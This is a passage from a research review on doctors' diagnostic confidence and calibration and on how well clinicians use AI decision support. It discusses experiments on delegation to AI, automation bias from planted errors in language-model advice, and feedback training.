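Friedman's doctors appear underconfident only if a wish for help is treated as doubt. An internist who thinks she is 80% likely to be right about a seriously ill patient may well want a colleague's opinion, because a one-in-five chance of being wrong is a lot. If her diagnosis turns out to be correct, Friedman and colleagues would count her as underconfident, though she judged her chances sensibly. The 23 correct diagnoses in 100 for which the faculty wanted help may therefore reflect a good deal of ordinary caution. The figures are better evidence of resolution, since the doctors' wish for help did separate right from wrong diagnoses to some extent.

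The French result and the American one on harder cases are easier to reconcile. Doctors can have some insight into their mistakes and still appear no less confident about the cases they most often get wrong, because a gap of a few points between right and wrong answers barely changes average confidence. The French doctors were about 89% sure when they correctly called a case urgent and 84% sure when they missed one. If we apply those figures to the vignettes with red flags, a fall in accuracy from 87.5% to 57.7% would lower average confidence by about 1.4 points. A drop that small would be hard to detect in 60 vignettes and of little use to a doctor deciding when to slow down.

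The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is sometimes wider. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, rheumatologists put their chance of being right at 61% when the correct diagnosis was among their top three and at 55% otherwise. But *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with internal medicine residents, found a much clearer difference, with confidence 0.89 standard deviations higher for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones. The residents also reached correct diagnoses faster. So the French figure shouldn't stand for medicine as a whole. Clinicians' confidence may fall unusually little when they misjudge whether a headache is dangerous.

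### How the choice of cases affects calibration

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Lakhlifi and colleagues acknowledge that tricky cases may be overrepresented among their vignettes, which could have made the doctors look more overconfident than they are at work.

Part of the effect can come from how researchers choose cases. Suppose a GP sees 100 patients whose headaches all seem routine to her. Each time, she is 90% sure that the headache is harmless, and she is right in 90 cases, so she is perfectly calibrated. The ten serious headaches look the same to her as the rest. If a researcher builds a test from those ten and ten of the harmless ones, the GP is still 90% sure every time but gets only half the cases right, so she appears overconfident by 40 percentage points. If the test included only harmless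 headaches, she would get every case right and appear underconfident by 10 points.

This weakens the American study's evidence on calibration. Doctors got the two harder vignettes wrong 94% of the time, and nobody's ordinary practice consists of such cases. The GP's resolution is another matter, because she can't pick out the ten dangerous headaches in her surgery any better than on the test. (A test can also make resolution look too low, if the researcher leaves out cases that are difficult and look it.)

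The French study shows how much measured overconfidence depends on the mix of patients. Half of the vignettes were urgent, far more than a GP would normally see, and the researchers didn't tell the participants the proportion. The GPs correctly identified about 65% of the urgent cases and 91% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 78%. If only 5% of the cases had been urgent and the GPs had been as accurate on each type of case, their overall accuracy would have been about 89%. That is close to the confidence that the study's doctors reported, so they would no longer have appeared overconfident. But they would still have missed more than a third of the emergencies. A doctor's confidence can therefore match her accuracy across all her patients even if she is often wrong about the few urgent ones, where errors matter most.

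Easy tests should produce underconfidence, and *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* gives an example. Residents in anaesthesiology answered 80.9% of the questions correctly but said they were confident in only 64.2% of their answers. As in Friedman's study, participants rated themselves as either confident or not, so some of the apparent underconfidence may be caution. Their confidence was still informative, since they were right 90.8% of the time when they reported it and 63.3% of the time when they didn't. But they were confident in nearly a third of their wrong answers, and half of the residents gave at least one confident wrong answer.

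### From vignettes to patients

A vignette also removes much of the work of diagnosis. In the French study, every doctor could read in the text that a patient had a stiff neck. In a surgery, the GP has to think of checking the neck, and she may be distracted by other patients. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which doctors were more confident when they received all the available information than when they had to gather it themselves. In another, nurses were both less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Vignettes may therefore both make clinicians seem more accurate than they are in practice and raise their confidence, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

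Real practice has safeguards that vignettes lack, though. A doctor can examine the patient again, wait for a blood result or see how a treatment works before settling on a diagnosis. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* followed residents through 55 medical cases, and their final diagnosis agreed with the senior physician's in 51. The final diagnosis was usually among the residents' first suspicions, and in two-thirds of those cases they called it "practically certain". These figures suggest that the residents' high confidence was justified.

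A senior physician's agreement is weak evidence that a resident is right, because two people working from the same notes and test results may make the same mistake. Studies of real patients generally have difficulty establishing who was right. In the Oxford review, 20 of the 77 studies didn't measure accuracy at all, mostly because nobody had established the true diagnosis. As a result, the studies closest to practice often can't show whether confidence was justified.

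*Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*, a widely cited review, argues that most diagnoses are correct but that doctors underestimate how likely theirs are to be wrong. Their accuracy may help to explain this, because doctors who are rarely wrong have few chances to learn what being wrong feels like.

### Specialty and seniority

Senior doctors and specialists have an advantage mostly in accuracy, rather than in knowing their limits. In Friedman's study, faculty were right more often than residents, but whether they wanted help was no more often in line with whether they were right. In the American study of easier and harder cases, a doctor's age was unrelated to either accuracy or confidence. Lakhlifi and colleagues found no effect of seniority or specialty on how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. That last result is weak evidence, because each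 specialty had only 15 to 19 doctors and more than half of the participants had ten years' experience or less.

The French specialists did differ in the mistakes they made:

| | Neurologists | Emergency physicians | GPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases missed, out of 30 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Non-urgent cases called urgent, out of 30 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 77% | 78% |

The GPs missed more than twice as many urgent cases as the neurologists did, although their overall accuracy was only about four points lower. Lakhlifi and colleagues suggest that neurologists see more patients who need urgent investigation, while GPs and emergency physicians also have to avoid referring too many people. If so, a GP's confidence reflects a habit that suits her usual patients, and she can't use it to recognise when a patient is unlike them.

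Studies of other specialties have mixed results. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, medical students were the most overconfident about images of skin conditions. They were less accurate than the residents and certified dermatologists, who were about equally accurate. The students were also less confident than the dermatologists, but not by enough to match their lower accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care doctors and medical students on middle-ear disease, and the most experienced group was both the most accurate and the most confident. But among the rheumatologists, years of experience were unrelated to accuracy.

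Aiyer and colleagues also found that calibration doesn't always improve with experience, though experienced clinicians seem better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. They think accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a doctor gathers, whereas confidence depends more on years of experience and the amount of information.

### Does doubt lead to asking for help?

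Even a well-founded doubt protects a patient only if the doctor acts on it. In the American study, more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests, as we would expect if doctors act on their doubts. They also asked for more reference material on the harder cases, but not for more second opinions or referrals, according to Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval*. Singh told CRICO that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out."

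The study is better evidence that the doctors mostly lacked doubts than that they had doubts and ignored them, since their confidence was only 0.8 points lower on the harder cases.

Research on doctors at work gives mixed results. Aiyer and colleagues describe one study in which hospital doctors with lower confidence ordered more tests, and another in which better-calibrated pathologists were more likely to request tests when they were unsure. However, higher confidence has also been associated with more referrals to specialists. This makes sense if the doctor is confident that the patient has a serious condition. A GP who is sure that a patch of skin is a melanoma refers the patient at once, while one who is unsure may decide to look at it again in a month. Counting referrals therefore won't show how often doctors ask for help because they doubt themselves.

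Looking for more information can also remove a clinician's doubt without correcting the underlying mistake. In one study in the Oxford review, additional details about a patient made clinicians more confident even though the details had no diagnostic value. An unsure doctor who orders three more tests may be reassured by the number of results.

Asking a colleague can also lower a doctor's standing, and Scientific American questions why medicine so strongly encourages "sticking to your guns". The loss is probably greatest for trainees, whose supervisors are also judging them. According to Aiyer and colleagues, junior clinicians may be less likely to mention a possible error, or to share something that only they know about the patient, when more experienced clinicians are present. They also note that teams tend to listen more to confident members. A trainee who wants her seniors to take her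 seriously thus has a reason to sound surer than she is, and a supervisor may take her confidence as a sign that she needs no help.

Vignettes don't capture the trouble and embarrassment of asking for help. A resident can tell a researcher that she would like help without having to wake a consultant at two in the morning. Faculty in Friedman's study wanted help with 37 of 50 mistakes, which is probably the most that a system relying on doctors to ask could catch, and in practice they may ask much less often. Software that doctors can consult in private removes much of the embarrassment, but it doesn't help with the other 13 mistakes, which they don't suspect.

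## Do clinicians rely on decision support in the cases where they need it?

Even a doctor who turns to the software whenever she has doubts may do worse than one who always follows it. To see roughly how well she would have to choose which patients to hand over, suppose a GP sees 100 patients with skin complaints. Sixty have conditions she knows well, and she diagnoses 90% of these correctly. The other 40 have conditions she seldom sees, and she diagnoses only 40% of these correctly. Her software is right 80% of the time with both groups. She can hand any patient over to it and diagnose the rest herself.

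| What the GP does | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses everyone herself | 70 |
| Hands over 40 patients at random | 74 |
| Hands over 40, of whom 28 are unfamiliar cases | 80 |
| Follows the software for everyone | 80 |
| Hands over exactly the 40 unfamiliar cases | 86 |

If she chooses perfectly, she gets 54 of the familiar cases right and the software gets 32 of the unfamiliar ones, for a total of 86. If she chooses at random, only about 16 of the 40 patients she hands over will be unfamiliar cases. Each time she replaces a familiar patient in that group with an unfamiliar one, she gains half a correct diagnosis on average, because she would have been right about the first 90% of the time and the second only 40%. The total is 66 plus half the number of unfamiliar cases among the 40, so she needs 28 of them to match the 80 she would get by always following the software.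 With 27, she would fall slightly short, even though she had chosen far better than chance.

In general, a doctor improves on the software only if she is more accurate than it is on the cases she decides without it. The faculty internists in Friedman's study were right about 68% of the time when they wanted no help. Software that got more than 68% of those cases right would have been more accurate than they were.

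### Do people hand over the right cases?

In the closest experiment to this example, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*) asked members of the public, recruited online, to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten possible labels for each. An image-recognition program labelled 77 correctly, and 149 people working alone averaged about 72. Another 154 people could hand pictures to the AI. They knew how accurate it was and earned the same money for a correct answer whether they or the AI gave it. They averaged 74, which was worse than the AI and not detectably better than people working alone.

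The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided which pictures to pass to a person. A further 146 people labelled every picture, and the researchers used their answers only where the AI estimated its own chance of being right at below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Joint accuracy rose to 87%. The combination did worse than the AI alone in only three of the 146 pairings.

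Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 453 people, to check whether people were reluctant to use the button. Participants also rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. Those who received no guidance handed over 13% of the pictures. A second group was told to keep a picture only if they were fully certain, and they handed over 34%. For a third group, the computer applied this rule automatically. Accuracy was 74.8% without the rule, 76.7% when people were told the rule and 77.5% when the computer enforced it, which only matched the AI's accuracy.

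Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to delegate but couldn't judge the limits of their own knowledge. Their best evidence comes from the hard pictures, which fewer than 70% of people could label. Within this group, people felt no less certain about very hard pictures than moderately hard ones, and were no more likely to delegate them. They did distinguish degrees of difficulty among the easier pictures, where they had less need to.

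The conclusion is probably too harsh. When people without the rule kept a picture, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty and 87% at the highest. Their certainty was therefore a useful guide to whether they were right, even though the averages for hard pictures don't show this. The disappointing result was also partly due to the AI's errors. Either the person or the AI was right about 89.9% of the pictures, and people alone were right about 71.7%, so the AI was right about roughly 18 of every 28 pictures that people got wrong, or about 64% rather than 77%. The GP in the example had software that was equally accurate for familiar and unfamiliar conditions. If real software is less accurate for the same patients the doctor finds difficult, she gains less from handing them over, however well she chooses.

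### Does overconfidence stop people taking advice?

Someone who overrates herself would presumably reject advice she needs. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this on 249 online volunteers, who answered logic questions, saw the advice of an AI that was right about two-thirds of the time, and could then change their answers. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. He and colleagues compared people who guessed too low, correctly and too high:

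| | Guessed too low | Guessed correctly | Guessed too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He and colleagues read these results as evidence that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance. The first three rows fit that reading, but the last doesn't. People who overestimate themselves should be good at sticking to their own correct answers, but they were the worst at it.

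A simpler explanation is the way He and colleagues formed the groups. They sorted people by comparing their guesses with their scores on the same six questions, so bad luck could make someone an overestimator and good luck could make someone an underestimator. Among the volunteers who then took a tutorial and answered six more questions, the overestimators went from 46% to 51% and the underestimators from 73% to 55%. Regression to the mean would also shrink the gap in this way, from 27 points to four, though He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that overconfidence causes people to reject advice.

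Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, avoided this problem by measuring people's self-knowledge on one set of photographs and the benefit of advice on another. They asked 732 people to state the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs of faces was over 21. Two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. These participants knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

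Advice raised accuracy by about 7 points, from 65.5%. People who were less accurate to begin with gained more because they had more mistakes to correct. Among equally accurate people, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. An improvement of one standard deviation in this measure, roughly the difference between an average person and someone better calibrated than five in six people, was associated with an extra gain of 1.4 points. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points, while people who were good at it but misjudged themselves gained less than 3.

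Overconfident and underconfident people did relatively badly on different photographs. More confident people did so where the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, and less confident people did so where it was wrong. This is better evidence than He and colleagues' that misjudging oneself leads to misusing advice. However, Caplin and colleagues didn't alter anyone's calibration, and people who know their own accuracy may differ from others in other ways that help them use advice.

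The participants who stood to gain most from the AI also tended to be among the worst calibrated, though part of this follows from how the measures are calculated, as in the French headache study. Of the participants who had the AI's help, 68% did worse than they would have by always copying its answer. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, so few people can have had good reason to overrule it on many photographs.

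### Are radiologists any different?

Radiologists provide the best test of whether these results apply to clinicians, because researchers have recorded their probability estimates with and without AI on the same kind of task. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists estimated the probability that chest X-rays showed various abnormalities, sometimes with an AI's predictions beside the image. As Caplin and colleagues describe it, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. The radiologists used the predictions but combined them badly with what they saw for themselves.

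Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed data on 227 radiologists from this work to see whether the pattern in the photograph experiment, which he helped research, held for experts. He counted a radiologist as correct if her estimate was on the same side of 50% as the average of five expert readers. By that measure, radiologists were right about 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it, or about one fewer error per 200 judgements.

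The same pattern appeared, but the effects were much smaller. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 0.49 points from the AI, almost as much as the AI's average benefit. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained an extra 0.69 points.

Neither figure is very secure. The link with calibration falls just short of statistical significance if every radiologist counts equally, and it is weaker still if calibration error is measured within each band of confidence rather than as the gap between two averages. Most of the radiologists also saw different X-rays with and without AI, which adds noise. Martin's result makes it more plausible that self-knowledge helps experts use advice, but a difference of half a percentage point is hardly large enough to base hospital policy on.

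### When the advice is wrong

In the photograph-labelling experiment, people had to choose before they knew the AI's answer. Clinical software usually shows the doctor its answer first, which in principle lets her do much better. If the GP in the invented example and her software make mistakes independently, at least one of them will be right about 94 of the 100 patients. To get all 94 right, she would have to judge both the software's advice and her own, and recognise which was correct every time they disagreed.

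*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors with AI training could rely on decision support in the cases where they needed it. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

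Three assessors, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

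Only half of the flawed group's vignettes contained planted errors, so the loss on those was probably about twice the overall 14-point gap, or 28 points each if the whole gap came from them. But presumably no hospital would tolerate errors in half of all cases, so the overall gap is a poor guide to how a real tool would affect a doctor's average.

The doctors could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% of the participants in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors. Having the choice therefore did not protect them from wrong advice. A doctor who asks because she is unsure is poorly placed to spot an error in the reply.

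As with referrals, the rate of consultation can't show whether the doctors asked about the cases they would have got wrong.

### Would wrong advice from anyone do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have lowered the doctors' scores, so the trial doesn't demonstrate a bias towards machines. They are right about the design, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, but by that standard doctors misled by errors in a textbook would also show automation bias.

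An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), made the comparison that this trial lacks. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, correct in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but half of the doctors believed the suggestions came from an AI system and the other half believed they came from an experienced radiologist.

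The labelled source of the advice made no detectable difference to accuracy. Radiologists did 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors did 38% better. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, yet they were just as likely to be misled by it. This supports the objection that what looks like deference to a machine may be a more general tendency to agree with a suggestion one has already been given.

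However, a language model's advice can differ from a colleague's in style as well as label. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the possibility that fluent, assured prose makes people more inclined to accept an answer, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly. The doctors in Gaube's study saw a brief diagnosis rather than several paragraphs of confident argument.

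Who gave the bad advice matters less for this report's question than whether the doctor could have recognised it. Two of the X-rays had abnormalities in places doctors are known to overlook, behind the heart and at the very top of the lungs. On these, the gap between doctors given correct advice and doctors given wrong advice was especially large. A doctor who doesn't think to look behind the heart especially needs advice, but she also has no finding of her own to check it against.

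Some of the doctors seem to have had doubts. Both groups were less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, and the radiologists in particular rated the wrong advice as lower in quality than the correct advice. Many still made the wrong diagnosis.

Gaube and colleagues also sorted the doctors by how they responded to wrong advice, which each doctor saw only twice. Among radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times and 28% were right both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Most of the apparent difference between individuals within each group could be luck. Radiologists went wrong in about half of these cases, so chance alone would have left 25% wrong both times and 25% right both times. The same calculation for the other doctors, who went wrong more often, gives 39% and 14%. The results are therefore weak evidence that hospitals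 could divide doctors into a gullible group and a critical one. Luck may also explain why nothing else the researchers measured about the doctors predicted who would be misled.

Showing clinicians the basis of a recommendation, as the American exemption expects software to do, doesn't necessarily help them judge whether to follow it. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in AI, but may also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations too much. In He and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer didn't help people decide when to follow it. An explanation helps a doctor only if she knows enough to find the flaw in it, and in an unfamiliar case she may not.

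### When good advice goes unused

Doctors also fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgement. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine to use conventional resources with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 doctors. Those with the model had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

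The doctors had access to a model that did considerably better on these vignettes than they did, but that access closed little of the gap. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this was underreliance. A doctor may have consulted the model and rejected a correct answer, felt sure and never asked, or asked in a way that produced a poor reply. Only the first is underreliance in the strict sense. Poor self-monitoring would lead to the second, and a better model would not prevent it.

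The trial used an early model, but the pattern isn't limited to one product. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the doctor or the AI, whichever was better. In the invented example, a typical team would score no more than 80 out of 100, without the six extra diagnoses that good choices would add.

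If a doctor using an AI does no better than the AI alone, the doctor may have chosen badly when to follow it, or may have had little to gain by choosing well. When the two tend to make the same mistakes, no way of combining their judgments could improve the results much.

### Does experience predict who benefits?

Jackson and colleagues found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than inexperienced ones, but studies disagree, so job title may not tell a hospital who will use the advice well. Doctors' existing attitudes to AI also influenced whether they accepted its recommendations, which suggests that some decide how much to rely on it before seeing the patient.

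The disagreement is less surprising if experience affects the tool's value to doctors in two opposing ways. Experienced doctors make fewer mistakes, so good advice helps them less. They are also better at resisting bad advice, so they lose less when the software is wrong.

An experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, gives a good idea of the second effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category of suspicion, after seeing a category that they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the readers' trust. Of the other 40, the researchers made 12 wrong. The proportion of mammograms that readers categorised correctly depended on the suggestion as follows:

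| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the software's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely to be right as the least experienced, though they were still wrong more often than not. We can't tell from these figures which group would have been better off without the software, because they compare good advice with bad rather than with none.

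They do suggest that the value of experience depends on the tool. At the experiment's error rate of 12 in 40, inexperienced readers would get about 62% of mammograms right overall and very experienced ones about 71%. If the software were wrong only 5% of the time and people responded to it in the same way, the figures would be about 77% and 80%. A researcher who tested a very accurate tool might therefore conclude that experience hardly matters, while one who tested a poor tool would find that it matters a great deal. (People might well respond differently to a tool that was almost always right, and check it less.)

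Studies of overall benefit haven't produced a clearer answer. Martin reports that Yu and colleagues, who examined 140 of the radiologists in the chest X-ray data, found that radiologists' performance without AI did not consistently predict how much they gained from it. In Martin's own larger sample, accuracy was clearly linked to benefit only when he took calibration into account. Two equally accurate radiologists may benefit differently from the same software because one has a better idea of how often she is wrong, and a study that records only skill or seniority would miss this.

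*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested specialists on diseases that few of them had ever seen, where experience might be expected to help least. Forty-two intermediate and senior orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, first on their own and then with a language model's help. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they benefited, but the study was probably too small to detect a difference and included no junior doctors.

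## Can feedback, training or work with AI improve clinicians' self-judgement?

If well-calibrated people gain more from advice, a hospital might try to improve its doctors' calibration before giving them decision-support software. The obvious method is to tell them when they are wrong. Researchers in Rotterdam tested this in several experiments and found that it worked better on easy cases than on hard ones.

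### Telling doctors the right answer

Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, gave six short cases to 42 specialists and 43 second-year medical students. Half saw the correct diagnosis after each of the first three cases. Everyone then diagnosed the last three without feedback. The researchers scored both confidence and correctness as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the gap between them. On the last three cases, the average gap was 0.18 for people who had seen the earlier answers and 0.26 for those who hadn't, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

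The cases were easy, though, especially for the specialists, who scored 91% over all six. On easy cases, a doctor can improve her calibration just by noticing that they are easy and saying she is confident every time. A specialist who did that would have had an average gap of about 0.09 over the six cases, smaller than the 0.14 for specialists with feedback on the last three. The experiment therefore can't show whether feedback helped anyone tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

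Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tested the idea again with harder cases. Sixty-nine first-year GP trainees diagnosed 12 written cases, such as low back pain caused by a spinal infection. Half saw the correct diagnosis after every case. Both groups scored a little over 40%, and feedback made no detectable difference to their calibration.

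In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Kuhn and colleagues separated the cases that residents got right from those they got wrong. Confidence ran from 1 to 9:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Confidence when wrong | 5.30 | 5.11 |
| Difference | 1.19 | 0.79 |

Residents who received feedback were less sure of their correct diagnoses and hardly less sure of their wrong ones. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their own mistakes made the residents more cautious about everything. The narrower gap between confidence in correct and wrong diagnoses (last row) could be due to chance. But feedback would have to widen that gap to help residents know which patients to ask about, and there is no sign that it did.

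Learning only the correct diagnosis may not be enough, because a resident who finds out that the back pain was an infection still doesn't know which detail should have made her doubt her answer. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) therefore compared two kinds of feedback in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*. Dutch medical students at or near the start of their hospital placements read 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five diagnoses. Some learned only whether they were right, some also got an explanation of how to recognise the correct diagnosis, and the rest got no feedback. All then read ten new X-rays without help.

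| | No feedback | Right or wrong | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new X-rays | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Mean confidence, as a percentage | 57% | 64% | 64% |

The students' confidence matched their accuracy more closely in both feedback groups, especially the group that got explanations. But this was mainly because they became better at reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points and their confidence by only about 6, so their accuracy largely caught up with the confidence they would have had anyway. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the students became better at judging themselves. Feedback didn't improve calibration on the difficult X-rays, although the test included only two of them.

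Patients benefit if a doctor's skill improves to match her confidence. But that is different from learning to notice when she is overconfident, and the improvement in skill probably won't carry over to conditions she hasn't practised.

### Showing what good work looks like

*Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians* (Pattni, Scaffidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies of whether watching themselves on video helps surgeons and other doctors who perform procedures assess themselves more accurately. Five found an improvement.

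Watching a video of somebody else, usually an expert, improved self-judgement in three of the four studies that tried it, while watching a video of one's own performance helped in only two of eight. In one trial, 51 novices at gastroscopy (passing a camera into the stomach) watched an expert, themselves or both. Those who watched only themselves judged themselves no more accurately afterwards. This may be because beginners don't know what a good gastroscopy looks like, and a recording of their own attempt won't show them. But when surgical trainees operated on anaesthetised pigs, watching their own videos helped and watching an expert's added nothing, perhaps because they already knew what a good operation looked like.

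Most of these studies had no comparison group, so participants assessed themselves, watched a video and assessed themselves again. Of the 240 participants, 217 were doctors in training and 17 were medical students. The other six were fully qualified doctors, but they took part in the gastroscopy trial as novices. The review therefore provides no evidence about experienced doctors doing work they know well.

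Teaching can also change who feels confident. In Leopold and colleagues' knee-injection study, the more confident clinicians tended to do worse before they were taught the technique. *A qualitative study of self-evaluation of junior doctor performance* (Roland, Matheson and colleagues, 2015) reports that after instruction, the more confident clinicians tended to do better.

Perhaps the clinicians had different ideas of a good injection beforehand, and the teaching gave them a common standard to judge themselves by. But the original correlation was weak, and a change in its direction doesn't show that anyone's confidence matched their skill. Even if everyone had finished the course far too confident, the correlation could still have been positive.

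Many courses measure only whether participants feel more confident. Roland and colleagues held group discussions with 22 junior doctors about treating feverish children. The doctors knew that confidence and competence were different, but they couldn't agree on how to separate what made them feel confident from what made them feel competent. They preferred to talk about feeling "safe". A doctor who reports more confidence after a course may therefore mean that she has become more skilled, that she worries less, or both. If she only worries less, the course may have made her less likely to ask for help.

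### Why ordinary practice doesn't supply the feedback

In all of these experiments, somebody knew the right answer and told the participants soon afterwards. At work, doctors learn of their mistakes haphazardly, according to Rottman and colleagues (2023) in *Reimagining Maintenance of Certification to promote lifelong learning*, a companion paper to Fraundorf and colleagues' review. They may hear from a colleague they happen to run into, or from a lawyer's summons. A patient harmed by an error may avoid the doctor who made it. Hospitals now perform few autopsies, so some wrong diagnoses never come to light. Staal and colleagues add that doctors often take a lack of feedback as a sign that they were right.

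The feedback that does arrive may also be lopsided. A GP who refers a patch of skin as a suspected melanoma will usually get a letter from the dermatologist, but if she tells the patient it is harmless, she may hear nothing for years. So she learns about her false alarms much more reliably than about the cancers she missed, and could conclude that she worries too much.

Even complete feedback would accumulate slowly. Suppose a clinician sees 25 worrying patches a year and is 80% sure of each diagnosis, but is right 70% of the time. After a year, chance alone could easily put her score anywhere between about 52% and 88%. She is trying to detect a 10-point error, and she would need more than three years of cases before chance was unlikely to move her score by more than that. Researchers who train people in calibration often use 100 or more questions for the same reason.

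Hospitals could pool results and send them back to doctors. Kuhn and colleagues note that some surgeons already receive report cards comparing, for example, deaths among their patients with deaths among their colleagues' patients, but that no such cards exist for diagnosis. Doctors may not welcome this feedback. *Beyond receiving*, a review of how residents learn to use feedback, found that residents often felt anxious before feedback sessions and that criticism could provoke shame and defensiveness. None of the studies it covered examined how accurately residents assessed themselves.

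### What work with AI does to confidence

Decision-support software gives a doctor an immediate second opinion on every case, which she rarely gets in ordinary practice. In principle, she could use it to learn where she tends to go wrong. The main experiments on this tested lay people rather than clinicians, and suggest that people may adopt the software's level of confidence instead.

Koch (2026) reviews several relevant studies in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a very confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped using it. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Most participants were overconfident to begin with, and the shift made their calibration worse.

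Such a drift would be a particular problem for a doctor deciding whether to overrule the software. Her confidence is useful because it draws on things the software may have missed. If part of that confidence comes from the software, she has less independent evidence against a wrong answer.

Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked 246 people in a first study and 452 in a second to solve logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with or without a language model. In the first study, people with the model scored about 3 points above a baseline drawn from earlier test-takers but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most, shrank or disappeared.

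That last finding doesn't necessarily mean that AI gave weak performers more insight. A model that helps everyone can bring their scores closer together. If people also guess roughly the same score for themselves, low and high scorers will overestimate themselves by more similar amounts. The participants were also judging work they had done with the model. A doctor who knows how often she and her software are right together still doesn't know how often she would be right alone, and she needs that figure to decide when to overrule the software.

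Ma and colleagues (2024) tested ways of correcting people's self-confidence. Koch reports that better-calibrated participants relied on the AI more rationally and achieved better joint results with it. The study goes further than the photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues, which didn't alter anyone's calibration, but the participants were still lay people.

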